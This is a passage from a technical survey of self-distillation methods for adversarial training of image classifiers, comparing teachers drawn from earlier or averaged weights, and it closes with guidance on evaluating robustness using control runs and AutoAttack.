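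Anyone with a working version of temporal ensembling could run the missing experiment by setting η to 0, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the result with η = 0.9 and with early-stopped PGD-AT. With standard deviations of about 0.2 points, three runs of each would be enough to detect a difference of half a point. If the longer memory matters because it slows the rise in confidence, the two η settings should have similar accuracy at the best epoch, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and η = 0 should lose more accuracy by the last epoch.

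## Taking the targets from earlier or averaged weights

Unlike stored predictions, stored weights can provide targets for the current crop and for the adversarial example the attack has just produced. Storing weights also gives a wider choice of past states: the weights from one epoch or one update earlier, several sets from different stages of training, or a running average of all past weights.

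Most of the methods that researchers have tested use a running average. After every update of the student's weights θ, the program also updates the averaged weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

This is the rule of temporal ensembling, applied to weights after every batch instead of to predictions after every epoch. The average age of the weights is about 1/(1−η) updates. With a batch size of 128, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates, so η = 0.999 gives an average age of 2.6 epochs and η = 0.995 gives half an epoch. A copy from the end of the previous epoch is also half an epoch old on average. The main difference from an average with η = 0.995 is that the copy is noisier, because averaging smooths out the jumps between updates.

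Averaging also makes methods harder to compare. The averaged network is often more robust than the student, so many methods keep the average as the final model. If a method also uses the average as a teacher, its gain can come from distillation, averaging or both.

### Mean Teacher consistency

Mean Teacher is a method from learning with few labels in which the averaged network teaches the student. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, adapted it to adversarial training. (They are not the group that introduced TRADES.) The student classifies the adversarial example x′, the teacher classifies the clean image x, and the loss penalises the distance between the two predictions:

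$$H\big(y,\,f_\theta(x')\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x')-f_{\bar\theta}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The penalty has the same form as in temporal ensembling. Its weight also has the same form, rising along a Gaussian curve to w = 30, or to w = 10 for a wide network. The attack maximises the whole expression. The table compares the method with PGD-AT at ε = 8/255, using each method's best checkpoint.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, PGD-AT | Clean, Mean Teacher | AutoAttack, PGD-AT | AutoAttack, Mean Teacher |
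| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.62% | 83.56% | 46.96% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 86.84% | 84.52% | 51.56% | 53.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.96% | 58.17% | 24.13% | 26.03% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 88.96% | 91.67% | 46.41% | 50.71% |

The gain of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the effect of distillation, because the algorithm returns the averaged network as its final model, while the PGD-AT baseline uses no averaging. The baseline is also slightly weak, since other studies get between 47.5% and 48.8% from PGD-AT with similar networks.

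Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with temporal ensembling, which reached 50.30% under AutoAttack and 82.56% on clean images. Mean Teacher scored 0.45 and 1.0 points higher on these measures, respectively. This is the closest available comparison of averaged weights with averaged predictions, but it does not show that averaged weights make a better teacher, because only Mean Teacher benefited from an averaged final model. That could account for the whole difference.

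Their ablations better separate the effect of the penalty from that of averaging. Shortly after the first learning rate cut, the averaged network was clearly more robust than a student without averaging, but the two ended at a similar level. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was almost the same for both, and much smaller than with PGD-AT. The penalty, not the averaging, therefore reduced robust overfitting.

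The teacher can also be the current network. An earlier test used the network's current prediction on the clean image as the target for its prediction on the attacked one. PS-KD could not do this, because its teacher and student classify the same image. With an attack, the two predictions differ, and penalizing the difference again narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. However, with squared distance the penalty lowered clean accuracy, which the averaged teacher largely preserved on ResNet-18.

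The timing of the penalty also affects accuracy. When the Gaussian increase began at epoch 1, the network reached only 79.46% clean accuracy and 49.63% under AutoAttack. Starting it at epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut, gave the 83.56% and 50.75% in the table. Applying the full weight at once at epoch 100 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points but robust accuracy by only 0.2. Of the three values of η tested (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999), the largest worked best.

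### A falling temperature and a rising mixing weight

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (ADR) uses an averaged-weight teacher with η = 0.995 and replaces the one-hot label with a mixed target. It divides the teacher's logits on the clean image by a temperature τ before the softmax. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 during training while the mixing weight α rises from 0.7 to 0.95, both along cosine curves. This is meant to keep the teacher's output close to uniform early on, when it is unreliable, and to rely on it more as the teacher improves.

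The two schedules largely offset each other, so the target's softness hardly changes. Suppose the teacher's logits are 6, 2 and 0, with the true class first. The target is (0.84, 0.11, 0.05) at the start of training and (0.85, 0.11, 0.04) at the end. But the teacher's share of the target grows, so by the end the target depends almost entirely on the teacher's prediction for that image.

ADR's per-image adjustment, which lowers α by the gap g between the teacher's probabilities for its top class and the true class, makes a mixing weight as high as 0.95 safe. After this correction, the true class leads the teacher's top class in the target by

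$$1-(\alpha-g)(1+g) = (1-\alpha)(1+g)+g^2$$

This is positive for any α below 1, so a misclassification by the teacher never changes which class has the highest probability in the target. If g exceeds α, the program uses the plain one-hot label.

The table gives ADR's results with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Method | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
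| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.52% | 48.81% | 43.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ADR | 82.41% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 55.81% | 24.95% | 19.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | ADR | 56.10% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD-AT | 45.87% | 18.06% | 15.86% |
| TinyImageNet | ADR | 48.19% | 19.46% | 18.83% |

These figures are measured on the student, so averaging can affect them only through the targets. ADR raised robust accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points at the best epoch, with no real loss of clean accuracy. It also improved TRADES by 0.9 to 1.8 points. In five repeated runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 100-step attack averaged 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without it. The standard deviations were below 0.2, so the gain is not due to the random seed.

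With ADR, the network still lost 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 between the best and last epochs, compared with about one point for temporal ensembling. The teacher's age may explain the difference, because ADR's averaged teacher is only half an epoch old and follows the student closely as the student memorises the training labels.

A grid search over temperatures and mixing weights (α) showed that changing both during training gave better robustness than holding them constant. Among constant settings, clean accuracy was highest with a small α and a temperature of 3, while robustness needed a moderately large α. The right values also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 the temperature fell from 1.5 to 1 during training, and on TinyImageNet it fell from 2 to 1.5 while α rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

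Starting from a network already trained with PGD-AT, instead of from random weights, raised clean accuracy from 82.41% to 83.66% but slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 50.11%. It also requires an extra adversarial training run, and avoiding such a run is one of the attractions of self-distillation.

ADR adds little computation. On one GPU, an epoch of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 took 81 seconds with a ResNet-18 and 575 seconds with a WideResNet-34-10. With ADR, these times rose to 83 and 610 seconds. Across the three datasets, the average increase was 1.8% for the ResNet-18 and 4.5% for the WideResNet-34-10.

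One published comparison reports accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 of 28.50% for ADR and 26.03% for Mean Teacher. The gap needs careful interpretation because ADR's figure includes weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a separate method that perturbs the weights during training. With averaging but without AWP, ADR reached 27.51%.

### Robust overfitting as an imbalance

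Another possible explanation for why an averaged teacher helps involves the learning rate. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as a game between a trainer that updates the weights and an attacker that updates the perturbations. At a high learning rate, the two stay balanced and robust accuracy stays roughly level. Cutting the learning rate lets the trainer fit fine details of the training images, while the attack stays as strong as before.

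Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a class but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose an attack makes the network classify a dog as a cat by adding a faint pattern typical of cats. The network often misclassifies such training images before the cut, but afterwards it memorises them and learns to associate the cat pattern with "dog". An attacker can then make the network classify a test photograph of a cat as a dog by strengthening the cat pattern already in it. This is easier than before because the attack no longer needs a pattern from another class.

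Wang and colleagues first checked that the perturbations contain such patterns. They took adversarial examples that had fooled a network and relabelled each with the wrong class the network had predicted. Ordinary training on these wrong labels, starting from the same network, gave more than 55% accuracy on clean test images with their correct labels. With random labels, accuracy fell to about 10%. In the dispute over unsuitable labels, this supports the view that perturbed images contain usable patterns from other classes.

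In other tests, a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, showed no robust overfitting while the learning rate stayed at 0.1, but the decline began immediately whenever the rate was cut. Larger cuts caused larger declines. With a cut, the network later correctly classified most of the adversarial examples that had fooled it at epoch 60, compared with fewer than 25% without one.

They also added weak non-robust features to the training images and continued training for ten epochs. At a lower learning rate, stronger features caused a clearly larger loss of robustness, but at the original rate the effect was much smaller. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because they changed the features directly rather than only observing them.

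The evidence from pairs of classes is weaker. If attacks had often made the model classify training images of dogs as cats before the cut, they more often made it classify test images of cats as dogs afterward. The explanation predicts this pattern, but similarity between classes would produce it too, because any general loss of robustness should increase confusion between cats and dogs more than between cats and trucks, in both directions. Without a cut there was almost no correlation, but there was also no loss of robustness, so this comparison doesn't rule out similarity as the cause.

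Under this explanation, very strong attacks should also restore the balance. As Wang and colleagues increased the perturbation limit during training, robust overfitting grew until about ε = 10/255 and then shrank. Wei, Guo and Wang's CIFAR-10 networks fit this pattern, with a late decline of 5.3 points at ε = 8/255 but only 3.2 at 16/255. Label noise alone explains this result less well, since larger perturbations should make the labels worse.

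However, the decline also began without a cut in the learning rate in Dong, Liu and Shang's wide network and in Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, which used a lower learning rate. The ability to memorise seems to depend on the size of the network and the level of the learning rate, as well as on a sudden change in that rate.

### Bootstrapped adversarial training

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to restore the balance: distillation from averaged weights, a smaller cut in the learning rate, and a stronger attack after the cut. The distillation loss, which they call bootstrapped adversarial training (BoAT), is

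$$H\big(y,\,f_\theta(x')\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_{\bar\theta}(x')\big)$$

Both networks classify the current adversarial example, which the attack produces using only the one-hot label. The averaged weights use η = 0.999, and the penalty starts at epoch 105, five epochs after the first learning-rate cut.

The formula puts the student first in the KL term. If the code reverses that order, the loss is equivalent to training on a mixed target with mixing weight α = λ/(1+λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.91 at λ = 10. Rewriting the penalty as a mixed target also requires multiplying the loss by 1+λ to keep the same weight updates.

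Rebalanced adversarial training (ReBAT) combines BoAT with smaller cuts in the learning rate. For CIFAR-10 with the small network, each cut divides the rate by 1.5 instead of 10. The table compares ReBAT with PGD-AT and with averaging alone, at ε = 8/255. Wang and colleagues used held-out images to choose the best epochs.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
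| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 81.61% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 81.86% | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 86.38% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Averaging | 87.66% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT | 85.25% | 54.78% | 54.80% |
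| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 55.94% | 24.84% | 19.80% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | Averaging | 57.26% | 25.83% | 20.51% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 56.13% | 27.60% | 27.29% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 45.29% | 17.29% | 14.19% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | Averaging | 49.56% | 19.47% | 15.56% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 48.28% | 20.54% | 19.79% |

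ReBAT almost eliminates the late decline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 to 2.4 points lower than that of averaging alone in every comparison. An epoch on the small network took 136.2 seconds, 3.5% longer than the 131.6 seconds for PGD-AT. Adding a stronger attack after the cut raised the small network's best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.49% but lowered its clean accuracy to 78.71%.

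### What distillation adds to averaging

Measuring what distillation contributes requires comparing an averaged network trained with a teacher to an averaged network trained without one. The ablations of ADR and BoAT allow this comparison. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies at the best epoch, from training with the usual tenfold cuts in the learning rate.

| Method and network | Dataset | PGD-AT | Averaging alone | Averaging and distillation | Added by distillation |
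| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.85% | 0.92 |
| ADR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 27.51% | 1.24 |
| ADR, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 18.06% | 19.30% | 20.23% | 0.93 |
| ADR, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 54.10% | 0.13 |
| ADR, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 30.46% | 0.24 |
| ADR, WideResNet-34-10 | TinyImageNet | 20.76% | 22.77% | 23.01% | 0.24 |
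| BoAT, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 47.51% | 49.89% | 50.56% | 0.67 |

On the small networks, distillation adds between 0.7 and 1.2 points over averaging alone. On the wide network, it adds at most a quarter of a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance in single runs. Clean accuracy there falls by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADR, because the wide network used the temperatures and mixing weights chosen for the small one. When both methods also used AWP, distillation added 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, but no more than 0.3 on the other two datasets.

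A student that learns from averaged weights already gains part of the benefit of averaging. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, averaging alone adds 1.1 points and ADR alone adds 1.6, but together they add only 2.0. On the wide network, averaging alone produced a more robust model than the ADR student on all three datasets.

Distillation makes a much larger difference at the last epoch. Averaging alone did not prevent robust overfitting in Wang and colleagues' tests, because the average eventually follows a student that is getting worse. Accuracy fell from 49.89% to 43.83% with averaging alone, but only from 50.56% to 48.98% with BoAT. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the penalty, not the averaging, reduces overfitting.

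Smaller cuts in the learning rate achieve the same result without a teacher. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best and last epochs for averaged networks on CIFAR-10. In the last row, λ was 10 after the first cut and 60 after the second.

| Each cut divides the learning rate by | No distillation | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10, then 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 50.80% / 50.75% | 50.74% / 50.65% | 50.31% / 50.30% | – |
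| 1.5 | 50.81% / 50.58% | 51.13% / 51.22% | 50.52% / 50.50% | – |
| 4 | 50.38% / 46.95% | 50.87% / 47.88% | 51.00% / 49.02% | – |
| 10 | 49.89% / 43.83% | – | – | 50.56% / 48.98% |

When each cut divides the learning rate by 1.5, a network without distillation loses only 0.2 points between the best and last epochs. Distillation then adds 0.3 points at the best epoch. Of ReBAT's 3.6-point gain over PGD-AT, averaging contributes 2.4, the smaller cut 0.9 and distillation 0.3. The split depends on the order in which the parts are added. If distillation comes before the smaller cut, it contributes 0.7 and the cut 0.6, both still less than averaging.

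A developer who wants to claim a benefit for self-distillation therefore needs two baselines besides early-stopped PGD-AT: the averaged network without a teacher, and the same network with smaller learning-rate cuts.

### An actual state from one update earlier

*Learn from the Past* (LAST) uses a second network, the proxy, which has the weights from before the latest update. These weights are not averaged, and they are one batch old rather than one epoch old. The argument for using the proxy is that the attack targets only the current network, so an earlier state should be less sensitive to the perturbation.

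As evidence, *Learn from the Past* shows the gradients of the current and earlier networks with respect to a photograph of a horse. After an attack on the current network, its gradients no longer trace the horse's outline, while the earlier network's still do, and the earlier network's loss grows less. This single example illustrates the idea but does not measure how much protection one update provides, and attacks usually transfer well between nearly identical networks.

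LAST updates the weights in two stages. Let θᵢ be the current weights, θᵢ₋₁ the proxy, x′ the adversarial example against θᵢ, and r the learning rate. First, the proxy takes a training step on x′. Then the current weights move part of the way towards the result:

$$\tilde\omega = \theta_{i-1} - r\,\nabla L(\theta_{i-1};x'), \qquad \theta_{i+1} = (1-\kappa)\,\theta_i + \kappa\,\tilde\omega$$

The usual value of κ is 0.8. Subtracting θᵢ from both sides of the second equation shows what the rule does:

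$$\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i = -\kappa\,(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}) - \kappa r\,\nabla L(\theta_{i-1};x')$$

Each update reverses 80% of the previous one and then adds a new gradient step. The paper compares the rule to optimisers with momentum, but ordinary momentum repeats part of the previous update instead of reversing it. If the gradient stays constant, the weights move at κ/(1+κ), or 44%, of the normal speed. Some of LAST's effect could therefore come from smaller and steadier steps. Training a baseline with 0.44 times the learning rate would test this.

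With κ = 1, the current weights contribute nothing to the new ones. Training then alternates between two networks, each of which learns from attacks on the other. In the paper's test with single-step training, accuracy was slightly lower at κ = 1 than at 0.8.

The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 trained with a 10-step attack at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
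| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 81.95% | 47.09% | 13.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | LAST | 82.19% | 47.71% | 14.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 49.46% | 21.11% | 6.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | LAST | 48.15% | 23.11% | 8.03% |

The paper's headline improvements of 9.2% and 20.3% are relative and refer to the last column, where the absolute gains are 1.2 and 1.4 points. At the perturbation limit used in training, the gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.6 points, about the size of the baseline's standard deviation of 0.54. The gain on CIFAR-100 is larger, but its baseline is weak. Plain PGD-AT reached 24.1% to 25.0% in the studies of Mean Teacher, ADR and ReBAT, above LAST's 23.1%.

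None of these gains comes from distillation, because the main experiments leave out LAST's distillation term, which makes the proxy's prediction on the attacked image resemble its prediction on the clean one. The term is used only in single-step training at ε = 16/255, where the ordinary method suffered catastrophic overfitting and its robust accuracy suddenly dropped to zero. The two-stage update slowed the decline, and adding the distillation term, with a temperature of 6 and 95% of the loss weight, kept training stable.

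The two-stage update takes little extra time because the proxy's gradient replaces the current network's gradient. In single-step training, it increased the time per update by about 3%.

### Forgetting as a reason for several teachers

Targets from averaged or recent weights help little if the network has forgotten something it learned much earlier. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, argue that this forgetting happens because the attack changes along with the weights. Each epoch brings new adversarial examples, so training resembles continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones.

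In each of five stages of training, they collected adversarial examples that the network classified correctly. They then tested the final network on each set, where accuracy had been 100% at the time of collection. The table shows the results for perturbations limited by the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 91.43% | 89.21% | 90.65% | 90.21% |
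| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% | 87.87% | 88.33% | 89.25% | 89.35% |
| SVHN | 88.61% | 92.52% | 92.45% | 92.91% | 90.18% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.98% | 81.53% | 80.70% | 81.05% | 75.83% |

The network misclassifies some examples that it once got right, but the figures do not show a steady loss of old knowledge. On CIFAR-10, it lost more of the examples from stage 5 than of those from stage 2, and only the first stage stands out on every dataset. The score also covers only examples that the network had once classified correctly, so any later change can only lower it. If predictions on difficult images fluctuate, some correct answers will become wrong while a similar number of wrong ones become right. Counting both kinds of change would distinguish forgetting from fluctuation.

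Wang and Ding's method, Adaptive Multi-teachers Self-distillation (AMS), uses networks from several earlier stages as teachers. It weights the distillation loss for each image by the probability that the teachers give to the true class, so teachers that misclassify an image have little influence on its loss. They tested AMS on the same four datasets with PreActResNet-18 and wide networks, under attacks including PGD and AutoAttack. They report higher robust accuracy, little loss of clean accuracy and much less robust overfitting.

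A possible drawback of the weighting is that hard images receive the least distillation, because teachers give the true class a low probability mainly on these images. Hard images therefore keep targets close to the one-hot label, whereas Lee and colleagues found it helpful to give the hardest images the softest labels. Testing AMS with equal weights for all images would show whether protection from bad teachers outweighs this drawback.

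Each additional teacher needs its own copy of the weights and its own forward pass. By the earlier estimate for 10-step PGD-AT, four teachers would add about 12% to the training time and 180 MB of memory for a ResNet-18.

Sustainable self-evolution training applies a similar idea when new kinds of attack arrive one after another. Its teacher, the network from the previous round of attacks, may be a whole training run old. It preserves robustness to earlier attacks, which is a different goal from preventing overfitting to a single attack.

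### Choosing a past state

None of these studies compares a previous-epoch copy with averaged weights, so the choice between them depends on indirect evidence and practical limits. The table assumes a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and a 10-step attack. The times for ADR and BoAT were measured, the time for LAST comes from single-step training, and the rest are estimates.

| Past state | Average age | Extra memory | Extra time |
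| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy from the previous epoch | 0.5 epochs | 45 MB | about 3% |
| Averaged weights, η = 0.995 (ADR) | 0.5 epochs | 45 MB | 2–3% |
| Averaged weights, η = 0.999 (BoAT) | 2.6 epochs | 45 MB | 3.5% |
| Weights from one update earlier (LAST) | 1 update | 45 MB | about 3% |
| Several earlier stages (AMS) | Many epochs | 45 MB per teacher | about 3% per teacher |
| Averaged predictions, η = 0.9 | 10 epochs | 2 MB | about 3% |

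For most projects, averaged weights are the best starting point. They need no more resources than a copy from the previous epoch, are supported by much more evidence, and give a better final model even without distillation. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the average took only half a second per epoch. On a wide network, stopping early and using the average as the final model may be enough, without a teacher.

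Distillation is more useful when the model from the last epoch has to be used, for example because there are too few images to hold some out for early stopping. In that case, an average with η = 0.999 is a better first choice than one with η = 0.995, because it gives more weight to older models and so is slower to reflect the student's mistakes. Smaller cuts in the learning rate are worth trying before distillation because they require no extra network.

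Averaged weights also suit large datasets. The age of a previous-epoch copy, measured in updates, grows with the number of images, and Kim and colleagues suspected that their teacher was too old on ImageNet for this reason. The age of an average depends only on η. At 2,300 updates per epoch, η = 0.999 gives an average age of less than half an epoch.

Averaged predictions take the least GPU memory on CIFAR-10, but they do not match the current crop. A plain copy of the previous epoch's weights is useful for reproducing PS-KD exactly or for testing whether averaging matters. A program that already runs ADR can do this test by copying the student's weights into the teacher once per epoch instead of averaging them after every update. With η = 0.995, the copied and averaged teachers have the same average age, so any difference in robust accuracy between their students would come from the averaging.

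## Checking that the robustness is real

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example within the limit. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound. This matters in practice for soft targets because they change a network's confidence, which can make an attack miss, as happened with the first defence based on distillation.

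### The failure of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trains two networks of the same size. The first trains with its logits divided by a temperature T of up to 100, and its output probabilities become the labels for the second. The second trains at the same temperature but runs at T = 1 after training. Neither network trains on adversarial examples. The defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients that attacks use by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack.

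The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence on MNIST with small changes to the original attack. They made the network predict a wrong class of their choice for 96.4% of images by altering an average of 4.7% of the pixels. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, reaching a randomly chosen wrong class took an average change of 0.023 per colour value (about 6/255), compared with 0.013 for the undefended network.

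The earlier attacks had failed because of rounding. A network that trains at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger, since the division would otherwise leave its predictions too soft. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The effect on an attack follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image:

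$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give the two wrong classes probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.002. With logits of 600, 200 and 0, these probabilities are about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and 10⁻²⁶¹. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both round to zero, and the whole gradient is zero. PGD moves each colour value by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never changes. A tiny nonzero gradient would still change the image, because PGD ignores the gradient's size.

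Dividing the logits by the temperature T inside the attack restores the gradient. With the original attack, raising the temperature had appeared to reduce the success rate, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network.

The division did not make every attack succeed. FGSM still failed on the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one if the undefended network misclassified them confidently enough. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

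### Why adversarial training is a different case

In adversarial training with self-distillation, the student learns from adversarial examples, and the teacher only softens their labels. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) described adversarial training as one of the few defences that nobody had defeated. A mixed target at T = 1 favours moderate logits, so the gradient is unlikely to round to zero. That risk returns if a method divides the student's own logits by a temperature during training but not at test time.

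Moderate logits can still weaken an attack, because they change the direction of the gradient. For logits of 6, 2 and 0, the second class gets 88% of the probability assigned to wrong classes. Halving the logits doesn't change any prediction, but it reduces this share to 73%. An attack on the less confident network therefore uses more of its perturbation to raise the third class, which is further from overtaking the first. With nine or 99 wrong classes, the attack can spread its perturbation much more widely.

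A test of self-distillation therefore needs both attacks that do not depend on confidence and controls for other sources of robustness. The steps below are in the order a developer would do them.

### Step 1: train the control runs

Each control removes one alternative explanation for a gain.

| Control run | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| PGD-AT with early stopping | The method only prevents the late decline |
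| Label smoothing of equal average strength | Any softer label would help as much |
| Weight averaging without a teacher | The gain comes from averaging |
| PGD-AT with smaller cuts in the learning rate | A gentler schedule would help as much |
| PGD-AT with equal computation | The gain comes from extra training |

One can match the strength of label smoothing to that of self-distillation by recording $\bar q$, the teacher's average probability for the true class over the training images. The mixed target lowers the true class's probability by α(1−$\bar q$) on average, and label smoothing of strength s with K classes lowers it by s(K−1)/K. With α = 0.5, $\bar q$ = 0.6 and ten classes, both reductions equal 0.2 when s is about 0.22. Since α and the teacher's confidence change during training, the match should use their averages over the whole run or follow the same schedule.

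Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, show how much the averaging control can matter. They trained more than twenty methods with the same code on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT reached 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. A new method that reached 50% would seem a large improvement over PGD-AT without averaging, even though PGD-AT with averaging does slightly better. The gap of 6.2 points is far larger than the 1.1 to 2.4 points that averaging added in the ADR and BoAT experiments, so something else probably differs between the two runs. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging and strong label smoothing to every method, but the plain PGD-AT run cannot have used averaging. If it also lacked label smoothing, smoothing could explain part of the gap.

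A method with a previous-epoch teacher is easy to compare with a control that uses equal computation. The teacher adds about 3% to the computation of 10-step PGD-AT, so the control can train for 206 epochs instead of 200, with the learning-rate cuts moved in proportion. If a method trains its teacher separately, that training should be counted too. The controls should also get as many tuning runs as the new method. Trying five values of α and comparing the best with a single untuned baseline gives the new method an unfair advantage.

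### Step 2: choose checkpoints on held-out images

Researchers should set aside some training images before training and use them to choose both the settings and the best checkpoint, so that the test images are used only for the final measurement. Pan and Yao hold out 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them under a 10-step attack.

Results should include the last checkpoint as well as the best, because the best can come from before a collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) proposes ℓᵖ-FGSM, a single-step method that adapts the shape of its perturbations to the gradient. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained with it on CIFAR-100 under Pan and Yao's protocol, catastrophic overfitting occurred late in training. The selected checkpoint was from before then, so its accuracy did not reflect the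 collapse.

Every run, including the controls, needs at least three random seeds, because a single seed can miss a large drop in robustness. In another of Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, a control combined the ordinary FGSM step with a noisy starting point and a penalty on inconsistent predictions. On two seeds it averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On the third, its accuracy on held-out images under attack fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, and even its best checkpoint reached only 39.21%. Multi-step training is much steadier. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation below 0.2 points.

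Every run is tested on the same images, so the test set adds uncertainty even when the spread between seeds is small. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 test images and 1.6 points with 1,000. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because the difference depends only on the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. If there are 1,000 such images among the 10,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points.

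### Step 3: attack with AutoAttack

PGD is useful during development, but the reported robust accuracy should come from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein designed it to run without tuning, so a developer cannot weaken it by choosing poor settings. It counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Attack | How it works | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
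| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
| Square | Random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and Croce and Hein found that its loss often levelled off early, so a large number of steps does not guarantee a strong attack. The automatic step size corrects this weakness. The attack starts with steps of 2ε and, at set points, halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or if the highest loss has stopped improving. After each cut, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

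The second attack deals with confidence. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is in its basic form

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

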